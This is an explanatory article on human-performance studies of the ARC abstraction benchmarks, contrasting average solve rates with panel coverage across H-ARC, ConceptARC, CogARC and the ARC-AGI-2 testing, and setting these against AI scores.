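# Human performance studies on ARC and what they show about difficulty

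## What ARC asks of people, and the first attempts to measure them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of 1,000 visual puzzles for testing general intelligence in people and machines. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He published 800 of the puzzles, 400 for training and 400 for evaluation, and held back the other 200. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now maintains the benchmark and runs competitions on it, has since released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The original is now called ARC-AGI-1.

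The Foundation presents the whole series as easy for humans and hard for AI. The claim about humans rests on scores from a handful of studies, which tested different people on different puzzles and did not all count success the same way.

### One task from start to finish

Each puzzle, or task, shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets one test input, or occasionally two or three, and has to draw the output that the rule would produce for each. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as digits.

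ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes about the simplest task one could make:

```
Pair 1          Pair 2          Pair 3          Test
1 0  ->  1 1    0 0  ->  4 4    0 0  ->  6 6    0 0  ->  ? ?
0 0      1 1    4 0      4 4    6 0      6 6    0 8      ? ?
```

Every input has one coloured cell on an empty background, and every output is a solid block of that colour. The rule "fill the grid with whatever colour you find" fits all three pairs. A fixed colour such as 4 would not work, because the colour changes from pair to pair. The answer to the test is therefore a 2×2 block of 8s.

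Even this toy task requires the solver to generalise beyond the examples. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three pairs, but in the test it is at the bottom right, in a colour that none of the pairs used. A solver using the rule "look down the left column and spread what you find there" could explain every pair but could not solve the test. Real tasks require more, such as extending a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles or working out which shape appears most often.

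The solver chooses the size of the output grid as well as its contents, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet gave solvers three tries per test input, partly to allow for mistakes in entering the grid, and told them only whether each try was right or wrong. The Foundation now allows two tries.

Chollet chose this design because a developer can produce skill at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each task therefore has its own rule, and a solver should need only Core Knowledge, a psychologists' term for abilities that people have from birth or develop very early. Chollet's list covers objects that persist and touch, goal-directed behaviour, counting up to about ten, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment.

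### The argument that depends on "easy"

The Foundation uses these tasks to argue for a conclusion about AI, and its own phrases supply most of the steps:

1. People solve the tasks untrained. They are "feasible for regular humans without special training", according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).
2. AI systems do not solve them. ARC Prize (2025), announcing the second version, called such tasks "hard, or impossible, for AI".
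3. The human mind is "our only existence proof of general intelligence", as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* puts it, which makes it the reference point for judging AI.
4. So AI lacks something that general intelligence needs.

The Foundation defines the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

The claim about machines no longer holds for ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, OpenAI's experimental o3-preview model scored 75%, and 87% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the benchmark as nearly saturated.

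The claim about people is just as empirical, and it has to be tested by giving people the tasks, because reflecting on Core Knowledge can't settle it. It also has several versions, the most modest being that the tasks are "feasible for regular humans". The Foundation goes further on its web pages, calling the tasks "trivial for humans", or tasks that people "solve effortlessly", and its president said in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that "the average human can do these tasks". A task that three in ten people can solve is feasible for regular humans, but it isn't trivial, and the average human can't do it.

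### How 30% becomes 97%

Researchers have summarized human results on ARC with two different statistics. The average solve rate is the share of people trying a task who solve it, averaged over all tasks. Panel coverage is the share of tasks solved by at least one person. A stricter version requires at least two solvers, and the Foundation later used it to decide which tasks to keep in ARC-AGI-2.

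Suppose ten people try a task and each independently has a 30% chance of solving it. All ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. Exactly one succeeds with probability 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 12%, so two or more succeed about 85% of the time. A benchmark made up of such tasks would have an average solve rate of 30% and an expected panel coverage of 97%, or 85% if at least two people must solve each task. An AI system that solved half of the tasks would be well ahead of the typical person and far behind the panel.

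Coverage also depends on how many people tried each task. With two people instead of ten, the chance of at least one success drops to 51% and the chance of two drops to 9%, while the expected average stays at 30%. The average alone doesn't determine coverage. If people solve half the tasks 60% of the time and nobody can solve the rest, the average is still 30%, but no panel will cover more than half the benchmark.

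### Three people, then two

Chollet wrote in 2019 that a typical human could solve most of the evaluation set without previous training. The evidence was thin, as Chollet more or less admitted. Three "high-IQ" people had worked on the tasks without communicating, and each task was solved by at least one of them. This is panel coverage from only three unusually able people. It establishes that the tasks are feasible, which is what Chollet used it for. To support broader claims, Chollet hoped to collect a statistically meaningful amount of human data later.

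The other early figure covers the hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, records that two people tried the original private evaluation tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. The Foundation lists that set at 100 tasks, so the two testers presumably missed three and two, all different. Their results are good evidence that the hidden tasks are sound, in that a person can find each answer from the examples. They are almost no evidence about typical people, because two scores are too few to show whether the next hundred people would average 95% or 55%.

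### Ninety-five workers and forty tasks

The first real experiment came from New York University, where Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) recruited 95 people for *Fast and flexible* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They drew 40 tasks at random from part of the training set, leaving out any task with more than one test input or an output grid larger than 15×15. Participants first solved a very simple tutorial task and passed a short quiz on the instructions. Each then got ten of the 40 tasks, so about 23 people tried each task. They drew their answers in an on-screen editor and had three attempts at each task, in line with Chollet's rules. A task took about three minutes on average.

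On the average task, 83.8% of those who tried it succeeded, and the most common score was ten out of ten. Difficulty varied widely. Only 38.1% solved the hardest task, and people had more trouble with tasks involving logic, rotations or flips than with simple recolouring. Johnson and colleagues also point out that every task had at least one solver, but this adds very little, because even at a 38% success rate, all 23 people in a group would fail less than once in ten thousand tries.

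In their abstract, Johnson and colleagues report "an average of 80% of tasks solved per participant", but later papers usually quote 84%. The body of the paper gives 83.8% per task and 8.38 tasks out of ten per participant, which are the same rate, so the discrepancy doesn't come from averaging over people in one case and tasks in the other. The 80% looks like loose rounding. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) cites the 83.8%, and others round it to 84%.

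Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) used the lower number in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* but changed its meaning. They wrote that "most humans easily solve over 80%" of ARC tasks, which turns an average into a claim about most people and adds the word "easily."

They compared this with the best AI systems of the day, which solved at most about 20%. They noted in a footnote that the people and the programs had faced different tasks, a caveat that belonged in the main text. The winning program from a 2020 competition on the data-science platform Kaggle solved 21% of the hidden tasks, but Johnson and colleagues found that it solved 57.5% of their forty. This may be partly because its author could use the public training tasks to develop it. Still, people led by about 26 percentage points on identical tasks, compared with about 63 in the mismatched comparison.

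So the 84% comes from a fairly easy subset of ARC, training tasks with small outputs. It did not show how well people would do on the evaluation tasks, which researchers believed to be much harder and which matter more for comparisons with AI.

### An easier test, on purpose

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wrote in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that many of Chollet's ARC tasks "are difficult even for humans", and that a test this hard might hide real progress by machines. They built a simpler set in the same format around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each concept has ten tasks with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 test inputs. They wanted to test whether a solver could apply a concept across many variations, since a solver can get a single puzzle right for the wrong reason.

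The participants came from Mechanical Turk and from Prolific, a similar recruitment site. Most saw 17 tasks, including two for practice and three very simple ones as attention checks, and had three guesses at each test input. Accuracy ranged from 83% on the concept "order" to 97% on "clean up". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) gives the overall accuracy as 91%.

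These scores come only from people who showed they were trying. Of 482 initial participants, Moskvichev and colleagues removed 55 for empty or nonsensical explanations of their solutions and 12 for failing at least two of the three attention checks. All but four of those 67 came from Mechanical Turk, so the results exclude nearly a quarter of the Mechanical Turk group. Removing them was sensible because pretending to fail a task was always quicker than attempting it. But a filter like this can't perfectly separate people who didn't try from people who couldn't solve the tasks, and it tends to raise the average. People make some errors even on the very simple tasks, where Mitchell and colleagues later found 95% accuracy across all 482 participants.

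The number of guesses matters at least as much. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) counted only the first attempts in the human data and found an accuracy of 73%. Also with one guess, OpenAI's o3 model reached 77.1% when it read the grids as text, but at most 29.2% when it worked from images, as the participants had.

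The ConceptARC tasks have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. Partly for that reason, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 newly generated tasks covering the same 16 concepts and tested open-weight models on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63%. Each new task has ten test inputs, and every model got all ten right on fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

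ConceptARC could not provide a human score for ARC itself, because it was designed to be easier. It was easier at least for machines, since the Kaggle winner solved 21% of ARC's hidden tasks and 52% of ConceptARC. The human groups were also small, typically 8 to 14 people per test input, which is enough to estimate an average over a whole concept but unreliable for any single item. If only 70% of people can solve an item, everyone in a group of eight will still solve it about 6% of the time.

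The 400 public evaluation tasks therefore had no reliable estimate of average human performance until 2024, when LeGris and colleagues published results from about 1,700 online workers on all 800 public tasks.

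## H-ARC: 1,700 online workers on all 800 public tasks

LeGris and colleagues called their dataset H-ARC, for "human ARC", and reported their results in a 2024 preprint. The journal *Scientific Data* published the dataset in 2025 as *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*.

The preprint covers 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 783 on the training tasks and 946 on the evaluation tasks. Each person got five random tasks from one of the two sets, except for an early group of 241 who got ten. On average, about 12 people tried each training task and 10 tried each evaluation task. Participants had three attempts per task, as in Chollet's original procedure.

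Every participant received $10 for work that typically took less than half an hour. They earned a $1 bonus if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described their solution adequately, so pay hardly depended on success. LeGris and colleagues used only the first test input of each task. This made the test only slightly easier than the official one, because fewer than one task in twenty has a second test input.

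### Scores after one, two and three attempts

| Attempts allowed | Training: average solve rate | Training: panel coverage | Evaluation: average solve rate | Evaluation: panel coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

A task counts toward panel coverage here if at least one person solved it. The evaluation set is clearly harder than the training set: 74 training tasks were solved by everyone who tried them, compared with only 22 evaluation tasks.

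*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmark, states that the average worker solves 77% of the public evaluation tasks, but the preprint's figure is 64.2%. The survey may have mistakenly used the preprint's closest figure, 77.2%, which is an optimistic estimate for the easier training set.

Five tasks in each set had no solver, but only about ten people saw each evaluation task. If one person in four can solve a task, everyone in a group of ten will still fail it about 6% of the time, so a few unsolved tasks out of 400 are weak evidence that people can't solve them. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) lists five evaluation tasks that "948 humans" failed and reports that AI methods solved four of them, but 948 is the number of people LeGris and colleagues recruited for the whole evaluation set.

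Individual results also varied widely. In the evaluation group, 33.8% of people solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance of solving each randomly drawn task, about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. People who quit early raise both percentages, since a single success or failure could put them in one of these groups, but there were too few of them to explain the whole excess. Some workers were much better at the tasks than others, or tried much harder.

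### The people who left early

About a quarter of the evaluation group (242 of 946 people) left before finishing, compared with 90 of 783 in the training group. The 64.2% average covers only the tasks people completed, and 13.3% of the expected evaluation data is missing.

To test how much dropout could affect the results, LeGris and colleagues filled in each dropout's missing tasks with randomly chosen ones. They counted all of these as failures in one set of 1,000 simulations and as successes in another. Average accuracy on the evaluation set ranged from 55.9% to 68.9%.

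Simple arithmetic gives almost the same range. If people solve 64.2% of the tasks with data, which make up 86.7% of the total, and fail all the rest, the overall rate is 0.867 × 64.2%, or about 55.7%. If they solve all the rest, the rate rises by 13.3 points to 69.0%.

LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, because people also leave when they run out of time or have technical problems. The true figure is more likely to be below 64.2% than above it. The dropout rate was more than twice as high on the harder set, which suggests that some people left because they were stuck. The range accounts only for the missing data, so a different group of workers, or the same workers with a stronger reason to succeed, could score outside it.

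### A human lead of 56 points, or 18

The strongest AI system in the preprint's comparison had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs and chose its final answers by majority vote. It solved 42% of the evaluation tasks in two attempts. People led it by about 56 points on panel coverage (97.8%) but only about 18 points on average solve rate (60.2%). Under the pessimistic assumption about dropouts, the average falls to 52.4% and the lead to about 10 points.

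LeGris and colleagues also found 225 tasks that only people solved, two that only the GPT-4o system solved, and seven that neither solved. They again counted a task as solved by people if at least one person solved it.

The 56-point lead compares a group of people with a single system. Ten people with two attempts each can submit twenty answers, and only one has to be correct. The GPT-4o system generated far more than twenty candidates but could submit only two. An equivalent test would run the system ten times and count every task it solved at least once. Without such a test, the 18-point lead is the fairer measure.

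### Competence and performance

LeGris and colleagues defend the panel figure by distinguishing competence, which is whether any human can solve the problem in principle, from performance, which is how a Mechanical Turk worker "will typically do at the given pay rate". Performance could change with the pay, the time pressure or the people recruited. Of the tasks, 98.8% were solved by at least one worker and more than 90% by at least three. LeGris and colleagues conclude that human intelligence can solve any ARC task.

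In H-ARC, 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker, which is good evidence that people can solve nearly all of them. This result is more informative than earlier tests with a few hand-picked people, because the solvers were online workers assigned to tasks at random. But the figure combines the successes of many workers, so it doesn't estimate how many tasks any one person could solve.

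The panel figure would be a better guide to individuals if the people who failed could have succeeded with more effort. There is some evidence for this. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed 4,091 H-ARC trials and found that successful trials lasted about 27% longer than failures on the same task. The fastest quarter of failures had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Stopping early may have caused some failures, but people may also have stopped because they had no idea how to continue.

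CogARC, a Boston University study, gave the same 75 training tasks to two groups. *What common error patterns can tell us about human problem solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2024) reported 78.9% accuracy for 233 Mechanical Turk workers with three attempts per task. The full paper, *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), excludes the 13 who solved ten tasks or fewer and reports 80.1% for the remaining 220. The second group, 40 people recruited through a university job board and supervised over Zoom, reached 89.5%.

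The supervised group's first-attempt success rate on the median task was 69%, compared with 74% for the online workers, so its advantage came from second and third attempts. That fits the idea that supervised people keep trying. But the groups also differed in background, and the supervised group could see the examples while drawing, whereas the online workers had to switch between screens.

Even if effort explained the whole difference, it would account for only about nine points, while the gap between the average and the panel on H-ARC's evaluation tasks is about 35 points. Competence is a good reason to treat the average as a low estimate of what people can do, but it doesn't justify replacing 64% with 99%.

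### What makes a task hard

LeGris and colleagues found only a weak correlation between output size and success on the training tasks (−0.16) and essentially none on the evaluation tasks (−0.02), even though larger grids take longer to fill in and leave more room for slips. The correct output has 136 cells on average in the training set and 235 in the evaluation set. In CogARC, too, difficulty had almost no relation to grid size or the number of colours.

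The complexity of the rule mattered much more. Three raters scored each CogARC task by how many basic concepts its rule combined and how those concepts interacted, and their scores correlated with difficulty at 0.61. With practice, over as many as 75 tasks, the online workers started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate.

People also spend more time thinking about harder tasks. H-ARC participants took 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on evaluation tasks, compared with 4 minutes 19 seconds on training tasks. To separate thinking from drawing, LeGris and colleagues added up the pauses of at least five seconds in runs that ended in a correct answer. These pauses totaled 1 minute 37 seconds per attempt on evaluation tasks and 1 minute 6 seconds on training tasks. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the rule. The researchers could not establish why the evaluation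 rules are harder to find, but suspect that some operations are harder to notice, such as overlaying two parts of a grid and combining them by a logical rule.

Wrong answers were more varied on harder tasks. LeGris and colleagues divided the number of different wrong grids by the total number of grids submitted, and this ratio had a correlation of −0.88 with success on the evaluation set. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, since a task that nearly everyone solves can't produce many different wrong answers.

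A second attempt helped people much more than it helped the AI systems of 2024. On the evaluation set, it raised the human average from 47.8% to 60.2%, so people solved about 24% of the tasks they had missed the first time. The GPT-4o system rose from 38.5% to 42%, solving about 6% of the tasks it had missed. LeGris and colleagues see this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because people could rethink the task after learning they were wrong, while the GPT-4o system submitted the runner-up from its vote.

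### Wrong answers that people share

Errors vary more on hard tasks, but many are far from random. On one CogARC task, 44% of participants submitted similar wrong answers on their first attempt. On another, participants had to complete a red pinwheel pattern. Some attached the missing piece in the wrong place, some mirrored it instead of rotating it, and others drew the right shape in the wrong colour. Together, these three errors were more common than the correct answer.

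In *A Neurosymbolic Model of Human Reasoning on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, LeGris, Lake and Gureckis (2025) proposed a model in which people reason more approximately and with limited resources, rather than searching for an exact program as a computer might. The model alternates between explicit symbolic operations and statistical pattern completion, and they tested it against the errors in H-ARC.

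In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) then tried to reconstruct the rules behind individual wrong answers. They first removed likely slips and non-answers, such as blank grids, copies of the input and large grids with at most two wrong cells. These made up only about 16% of the distinct wrong grids. For each remaining error, they had a language model propose small edits to a program that solves the task correctly, then ran the edited programs and kept those that produced the person's answer.

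The method found programs that reproduced 49% of the wrong attempts. These programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten programs. About a fifth of the reproduced errors came from rules that fit only some of the examples. In one task, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

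A further 1.7% of the reproduced errors matched rules that fit every example but gave a different answer on the test. Those people may have found a reasonable rule other than the one the task's designer intended. The other half of the wrong attempts remain unexplained. The method could not add steps to a program, so these attempts may include more elaborate mistakes.

### Whether the same tasks are hard for models

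The same 2026 study compared human success rates on the 400 training tasks with those of two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort. The rank correlation between people and models was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both. Correlations among the models' results were higher, at 0.49 to 0.82, but three of the four sets of results came from GPT-OSS-120B.

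With only about a dozen people per task, chance affects the human success rates and weakens the correlations, but it can't explain most of the disagreement. Sampling noise accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in success rates, judging from how widely they vary across tasks. Correcting for it would raise the correlations to only about 0.35 to 0.40.

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study that gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problems. ARC took people the longest and led the models to generate the most text before answering. Within ARC, however, Wang found only weak correlations, from 0.16 to 0.30, between the time people spent on a task and the length of the models' reasoning.

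On the same task, people's failures tended to be shorter than their successes, while models' failures tended to be longer. Wang had only one attempt per model on each task, so the model result comes from comparing different models. Overall, human solve rates are a poor guide to which ARC tasks a model will miss.

### AI scores on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's o3-preview ended the human lead soon after the preprint, scoring 75.7% and 87.5%. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet reported that the higher score took 172 times as much computing power as the lower one, and that OpenAI had trained the model on the public training tasks. The publicly released version of o3 scored only 53% at medium reasoning effort in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2*.

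By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96%. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists several models at 98.5%, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores are not directly comparable with H-ARC's averages because they come from the semi-private set, whose tasks the H-ARC workers never saw. The Foundation also publishes some results on the 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that this Anthropic model failed five of them at its maximum reasoning setting and four at its high setting, a success rate of about 99%, compared with 60.2% for the average H-ARC worker and 97.8% for the panel in two attempts.

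Models may have seen the public tasks during training, an advantage the workers didn't have. Anthropic trained an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on both public sets, according to that model's *System Card* (2025). But Claude Opus 5 also scored 97.5% on the semi-private tasks, so familiarity with the public ones probably doesn't explain most of its lead over the average worker.

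## ARC-AGI-2: tasks kept only if two people solved them

H-ARC tested people on the public tasks, but official AI scores come from hidden tasks. For the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the ARC Prize Foundation had human results from only its two original testers, who scored 97% and 98%. In the technical paper *ARC-AGI-2*, the Foundation argued that outside studies could not fill this gap because they differed in participants, motivation, time limits and interfaces. The public evaluation tasks had also generally turned out to be easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested people itself.

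ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and private. The Foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, whose providers could in principle see the tasks, and keeps the private set for the final competition standings.

### Ninety minutes in a conference room

Between November 2024 and May 2025, the Foundation tested participants in conference rooms, mostly in San Diego, in groups of up to 34. Participants filled in a short survey, completed an interface tutorial, and then worked alone on randomly assigned tasks. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved.

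Over 515 sessions, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs (a test pair is one test input with its correct output). Of those attempts, 8,277 (62%) succeeded. The Foundation counted an attempt whenever somebody had a task open for more than five seconds.

An average session covered 26 test pairs, or about 20 tasks. At a 62% success rate, a tester would earn roughly $60 in bonuses. This gave testers a much stronger incentive to answer correctly than H-ARC's workers, whose pay hardly depended on success.

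### How a task got in

Foundation staff and partners wrote new candidate tasks and added unused ones from earlier rounds. They deliberately made more than they needed, then selected in four steps:

1. They kept a candidate only if at least two people had each solved one or more of its test pairs within two attempts.
2. They worked out what share of people had solved each task completely, and divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the three evaluation sets differed by at most one percentage point. Tasks that most people solved easily went into the training set, parts of which the Foundation never fully tested on people.
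3. They compared the tasks side by side and removed overlaps where a single program would probably solve both.
4. For final validation, two outside testers completed every evaluation task, and internal reviewers checked additional tasks that they had not written.

The first step is more lenient than the Foundation's usual summary that at least two people solved every task. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test pair, and a person who solved one out of two still counted as having solved the task. An AI system would get only half the credit for that, because its score on a task is the fraction of test inputs it answers correctly (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026).

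The final validation would close this loophole if two new people fully solved every evaluation task. But the paper's evidence for that step is a chart of how many participants had solved each task, which may just repeat the evidence from the first step.

### Six human scores for one benchmark

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Evaluation tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part |
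| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged task by task, after selection |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test pairs, pooled, apparently after selection |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all candidate test pairs, including rejected ones |
| 60% | "Average human performance" on the Foundation's website, for an unspecified set of tasks |
| About 53% | A critic's estimate for the semi-private set |

The 100% figure is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, and the other figures are averages. The 75% gives every task equal weight, while the 66% gives more weight to tasks that more people tried. The gap between them suggests that the Foundation gathered more attempts on harder tasks. Neither average covers the evaluation sets alone, and those sets should be harder than the 75% implies, because the easiest tasks went into the training set.

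The 53% comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The critic who wrote it read from the paper's chart that each semi-private task had about 4.8 solvers on average. The Foundation reported in a May 2025 post, also titled *ARC-AGI-2*, that about nine or ten people tried each task on average. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, and by ten gives 48%, so the critic concluded that average human performance was "53% or lower".

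The least reliable figure is the nine or ten people per task. The Foundation's post lists 1,417 candidate tasks, and 13,405 attempts at test pairs divided by 1,417 is 9.5. If that is where the figure came from, it counts a person twice for trying both test pairs in a two-pair task. Dividing by the 1,848 test pairs instead gives 7.3 people per pair, and 4.8 solvers out of 7.3 is 66%.

The estimate may need to be lower still, because the Foundation may have shown the semi-private tasks to more people than the average candidate task, and the chart seems to include people who solved only part of a task. A typical tester probably solved between half and two-thirds of the semi-private tasks, so 53% is a reasonable estimate, though the true figure could be higher. The Foundation has since released its human testing data, and counting the testers per task would give a better estimate than either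 calculation.

### 98% and 100% on the leaderboard

The Foundation's leaderboard has listed a "Human Panel" at 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. Anyone comparing the two scores would think the second version was slightly easier for people. ARC Prize (2025) encouraged this interpretation at launch by promising "the same relative ease for humans".

The 98% on ARC-AGI-1 is one person's score on 100 private tasks, while the 100% on ARC-AGI-2 combines many people's successes, after the Foundation had discarded every task that would have lowered it. Under the two-solver rule, ARC-AGI-1 would get only 95%, because its two testers apparently missed five different tasks between them. To get a comparable individual score for ARC-AGI-2, one person would have to attempt all 120 semi-private tasks. An ordinary session was far too short for that, and the LessWrong critic knew of nobody who had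 scored 100% on them.

### Hard tasks that pass by luck

Suppose only 10% of people can solve a task, and ten people try it. The chance that nobody solves it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. That leaves a 26% chance that two or more people solve it and the task is kept. If 20% of people can solve it, the chance rises to 62%.

The same luck inflates the measured solve rate. If only 10% of people can solve a task and it passes, it has an average of 2.3 solvers out of ten, so its measured rate averages 23%. A new group would do worse on it. For a task that half of people can solve, the inflation is less than half a percentage point.

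How much this matters depends on how many very hard candidates there were. The LessWrong critic counted over 300 that fewer than two people solved. If all 300 were tasks that only 10% of people can solve, about 100 others like them would have passed. That assumption is extreme, because some of the rejected tasks were probably unsolvable, but the benchmark could still contain a fair number of tasks that nine in ten people would fail.

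None of this undermines the Foundation's narrower claim that untrained people can solve the tasks. Two people who independently draw the same correct grid, cell by cell, have almost certainly found the rule. The Foundation set out to prove that the tasks were solvable, and keeping only those that two people solved is a sensible way to do that, but it's a poor basis for calling the tasks easy.

### Ambiguous tasks and skipped ones

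The critic also suggested that some tasks might have two or three equally valid answers, so success would depend partly on guessing which one the designer intended. The Foundation acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous and allows two attempts partly for that reason.

Two attempts are enough for a task with two equally good answers, but if there are three, even a perfect solver would fail a third of the time. The best AI system in the 2026 competition missed fewer than 9% of the private tasks, so tasks with three good answers could make up at most about a quarter of the set, and only if they caused all its failures. This limit might not hold if the system had learned which answers the designers prefer. The critic thought it more likely that the tasks were well defined but tricky, and the later AI scores support that explanation.

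A second complaint is that the pay made giving up quickly on hard tasks the best strategy. Testers had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so if they spent ten extra minutes on a hard task, they lost about $7 in bonuses from other tasks. The Foundation counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping would lower the averages.

The timings suggest that this was not the main cause of failure. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes and the median success 2.2, so a typical failure lasted at least as long as a typical success. Most participants also went through the tasks in order, as instructed. Still, failures were more common on harder tasks, where people may have needed much more time than they were willing to spend. The averages are therefore fair estimates of what people do in a few minutes, but they probably underestimate what people could do in an hour.

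### Occupation, background and ability

The Foundation found no clear, statistically significant relationship between performance and any factor in its survey, including occupation, industry, programming skill, mathematical background and experience with puzzles. It concluded that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge.

The result is evidence against the idea that only programmers or mathematicians can do the tasks. But testers differed considerably in speed and accuracy, and the faster ones tended to be more accurate, so some people were better at the tasks for reasons the survey didn't capture. People are often poor judges of their own aptitude, and random assignment gave some testers harder tasks, which adds noise. The paper reports no effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether there were no differences between groups or modest ones that the study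 was too noisy to detect.

The sample may not have been typical either. The Foundation describes the testers as members of the general public, but the LessWrong critic noticed that it seemed to call them "STEM Professionals" elsewhere.

### Harder by design

The Foundation wanted tasks that a program could not crack by trying huge numbers of simple transformations. It removed the ones that entries in the 2020 competition had solved, and built new ones around rules that interact:

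- Several rules can apply at once. In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and fits each into the hole with its shape.
- Steps can depend on earlier steps, as when each object's position follows from where the last one landed.
- Context can change the rule. Shapes might stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline.
- Symbols can get their meaning inside the task. In one example, small rectangles with holes form a key, which gives the colour for any shape with the same number of holes.

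The grids are also larger and contain more objects. In the earlier studies, grid size barely affected difficulty but complex rules did, so most of these changes should make the tasks harder for people as well as machines. The Foundation acknowledges in the technical paper that people could often solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, while every ARC-AGI-2 task takes some deliberate thought.

The Foundation's paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), later reported that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 task. The measured times don't support either number. In the Foundation's own study, completed tasks took an average of 162 seconds. Even if testers had spent every minute of all 515 sessions on tasks, they would have averaged only 207 seconds per attempt at a test pair. The harder evaluation tasks could still have taken 300 seconds.

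The 30-second figure is even harder to match. People took about three minutes per task in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, and H-ARC's workers spent more than a minute per attempt on pauses alone. Those interfaces were different and probably slower, so it would be unfair to compare these times directly with the San Diego times. ARC-AGI-2 tasks may well take people longer, but these studies don't support a tenfold difference.

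### AI scores from 3% to 91%

When the Foundation published its technical report in May 2025, no leading model had passed 5% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% at medium reasoning effort. The Foundation regarded scores below 5% as noise.

AI passed the lowest human estimate that December. According to scores collected by the AI company IntuitionLabs, a system that the startup Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.0% on the semi-private set. The Foundation reported that result on 5 December. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed with 52.9%, and its Pro version with 54.2%. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, according to the LessWrong critic's figures. The human testers cost around $10 for each task they tried, including the attendance fee.

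By early 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85%, which is also above the human averages of 60%, 62%, 66% and 75%. Most of those averages include tasks from outside the semi-private set, so exceeding them isn't quite the same as beating people on identical tasks. But even on the generous reading of the chart, where the average tester solved 66% of the semi-private tasks, the model was 19 points ahead.

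Competition entries were at a disadvantage because they have to run offline on four modest graphics processors and complete 240 hidden tasks in 12 hours. This allows an average of three minutes per task, about as long as a person takes. The winning entry that year scored 24.03% on the private set (ARC Prize, 2025).

The Foundation released the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed the 85% target. Another entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Frieder (2026) explains in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that several AI agents in this entry independently wrote and tested programs for each task, and another agent inspected and revised their answers.

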